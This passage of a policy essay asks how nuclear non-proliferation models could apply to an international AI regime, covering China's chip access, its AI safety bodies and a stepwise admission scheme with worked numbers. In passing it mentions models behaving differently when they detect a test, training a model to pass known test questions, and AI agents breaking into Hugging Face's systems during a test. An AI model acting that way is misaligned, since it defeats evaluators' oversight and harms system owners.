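Three of the four proposals use chips as a reward or a penalty. That should work on most countries, since very few can make advanced chips, but it works less well on China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that China was probably many years behind. If so, American chips should be valuable to Chinese developers, and the low orders may reflect a decision not to depend on a supplier that could cut them off.

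China would reform only if its chance of admission multiplied by the value of membership exceeded the burden of reform. The value of membership is falling as China's own chips improve. Washington's changing export rules keep the perceived chance of admission low, because Chinese officials can't be confident that a reward promised this year will survive the next rule change. Reform could also mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres that the armed forces use. An offer that would easily persuade Kazakhstan may therefore have very little effect on China.

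### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear comparison is strongest for hardware, because few companies can make advanced chips, large clusters need a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count the hardware they find. It is much weaker for models. Uranium safeguards depend on the fact that material missing from one place has gone somewhere else, but a thief can copy a trained model without taking the original, and nobody can recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

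The small number of leading states also weakens the case for sequential admission. In the model in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, the most willing states begin and can wait for the others to join. An AI treaty among Britain, Canada and Japan could set a demanding rule, but the most capable models would still come from American and Chinese companies that it didn't bind. The members could not impose the rule on either country by vote. But with only two leading states, each can bargain directly with the other and concentrate its intelligence services on one rival.

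The pace of AI development also makes open admission harder. China took more than five years after joining the NPT to set up proper licensing for nuclear exports, and North Korea took more than six to accept inspections. AI companies release new models several times a year, so treaty officials who need five years to gain influence may gain it only after the most important decisions have been made. Rules also become outdated quickly. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a computation limit set today will in three years allow systems with abilities that now require eight times the limit.

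Conditional admission can be too slow. A two-year waiting period protects the rules from a member that might not comply, but the candidate can keep training models in the meantime.

Governments ran most nuclear weapons programmes, but companies lead the development of AI, and a government can sign a treaty in good faith before it has any legal power over them. China pledged restraint on missile exports, but some firms that profited from the sales continued them. A useful entry test for an AI body would therefore be whether the government can stop a company from training or releasing a model, and whether it has ever done so.

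Inspectors would also need an agreed measure of compliance. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which somebody could make a bomb, and it can weigh and sample what it finds. AI has no comparable quantity. A tester may miss a dangerous ability that a more skilled one would find, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Two honest inspectors could therefore disagree about whether a state has broken its promise. Computation is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to danger.

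Finally, an AI breach can do harm before anyone has time to build institutions against it. North Korea tested a bomb more than twenty years after it joined the NPT, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers over a few days in July 2026, during a test, without any government having decided to break a rule. A warning system might have helped that week, but an entry examination or a treaty office at the foreign ministry would not have helped much.

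### Why China built AI safety institutions

China's arms control specialists grew in number through negotiations and foreign exchanges long before the country joined most of the relevant regimes. If the same has happened in AI, other governments could encourage Chinese safety work through contact, without admitting China to international AI bodies.

The timing suggests that China adopted its first AI rules for domestic reasons. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, deepfakes in January 2023 and generative AI that August, all before Britain invited it to the first international AI safety summit, held in November 2023. Much of this regulation concerns the content that models may produce for the public, which the Chinese government would want to control regardless of foreign opinion. The rules still gave officials experience in reviewing models and the legal power to stop a company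 from offering one.

Foreign contact seems to have mattered more for work on extreme risks. Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint warnings about losing control of AI. In February 2025, at an event around the Paris AI summit, Chinese universities and research bodies presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. China would have had less need for such an association if it had no foreign counterparts to talk to.

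China's domestic politics was moving the same way, though. The ruling party called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024, and Guey and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Beijing had long wanted to make international AI rules, not just follow them. A government with that ambition needs experts to send to meetings, as China needed them when it took its seat at the Conference on Disarmament in 1980.

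Domestic concerns probably produced the regulators, and contact with foreigners probably helped turn some Chinese experts' attention to extreme risks. Membership of the safety institutes' network can't explain either development, because China was outside it. Exclusion may even have encouraged China to build a parallel set of bodies, including WAICO. The argument about domestic defenders would have better evidence if one of these experts had persuaded a Chinese developer to hold back a profitable model, which is much harder than founding an association.

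### A regime that admits states in steps

The evidence on what members can take back suggests giving the most reversible benefits first and a vote last. An AI regime on those lines could have four steps:

| Step | What the state does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names an office that answers at any hour and reports serious incidents | Incident warnings from the others |
| 2 | Registers its large data centres and admits inspectors | Advanced chips, in batches |
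| 3 | Requires outside tests of its most capable models before release | Confidential evaluation methods and more chips |
| 4 | Keeps these commitments for two years | A vote on the rules |

The first step is open to all states, because even a government that others distrust may be the first to notice an escaped AI agent, and the others lose little by receiving its warning. From the second step onwards, admission is conditional. Inspectors employed by the regime would judge each state against a published standard. Admission would then require a two-thirds majority of the members, so no single rival could keep a qualified state out for unrelated reasons.

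Members would get access to evaluation methods after chips, because the methods are harder to take back. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, and some tests for biological dangers contain information that could help an attacker. The body could share general advice on testing with everyone. Bessent has said that the United States and China would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems, and separating general advice from the tests themselves could help in those talks too.

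The first case is a willing state, perhaps a middle-sized country with several large data centres and one ambitious developer. If the second and third steps are each a burden of 2, while the first allowance of chips is worth 4 to it and the evaluation methods with further chips are worth 3, it gains at each step. Before it can vote, it also has to hire inspectors, pass a law and overcome its own developer's resistance, so by then it has officials with experience of enforcing the rules. It has had to build these enforcement offices to get in, which is the outcome supporters of both designs want.

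A reluctant leading state makes its own chips, so the allowance is worth only 1 to it. It regards outside tests as a burden of 6 because they might expose its secrets or slow it down. It only names a warning office, and more generous chip deliveries won't persuade it to do more.

Such a state might accept tests if its main rival accepted them too. Suppose it loses 6 by accepting tests and gains 7 if the rival complies. It will agree only if it thinks the rival is at least 86 percent likely to comply (6 divided by 7). Few American or Chinese officials would have that much confidence in the other side today. The two governments could divide the exchange into six equal parts, starting with something minor such as a joint test of one older model. Each part would still require 86 percent confidence, but a government that misjudged its rival would lose 1 instead of 6, and each part that went well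 would give it more reason to trust its rival in the next. The leading states therefore need a separate bargain between themselves. The existing US-China dialogue could become that bargain if the two sides wrote down their promises and agreed on how to check them.

Now suppose that a third state registers most of its data centres but hides one, and secretly moves some of its new chips there. The regime delivers a batch before each inspection, and every inspection has a 30 percent chance of finding the hidden site:

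- chance of discovery within four inspections: 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76 percent
- average number of batches delivered by the time of discovery: 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3

The regime then stops deliveries, and the state never reaches the vote. Delivering in batches is much better than sending every chip at once, but the state keeps what it has received. If three batches are enough to train a forbidden model, the regime will have supplied the necessary chips before it catches the violation. Members should therefore base the batch size on how many chips a dangerous project would need, and make batches smaller where inspections are weak.

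A more patient state might comply for two years, gain its vote and then cheat. Before any of them has something to hide, the founders could guard against this by writing into the original agreement that a member's vote lapses after a joint complaint.

A government's prompt report of an accident should also not count against it, because governments that expect punishment for reporting will keep quiet. But if every report brought immunity, a government that had cheated could escape punishment by confessing just before inspectors arrived. The protection would therefore have to cover accidents but not deliberate breaches, and after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, officials may need weeks to find out whether it was accidental or deliberate.

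The chip suppliers could wreck the scheme without cheating. If the United States sold advanced chips to a friendly government that had skipped the inspections, as the nuclear suppliers did with reactors for India, every other candidate would learn that befriending a supplier was easier than reforming. The countries that control the supply, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, would have to promise one another not to make such exceptions. Pax Silica brings several of them together, but for a different purpose.

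Most countries would also need at least three years to complete the steps, because of the new laws and the two-year record required. In that time a state could train a dangerous model with chips it already owned, or copy one from somebody else. The other members could not penalize it by stopping deliveries or suspending its vote, because a state at the first step would have neither. They could warn one another and use sanctions or force, as they could have done without the regime.
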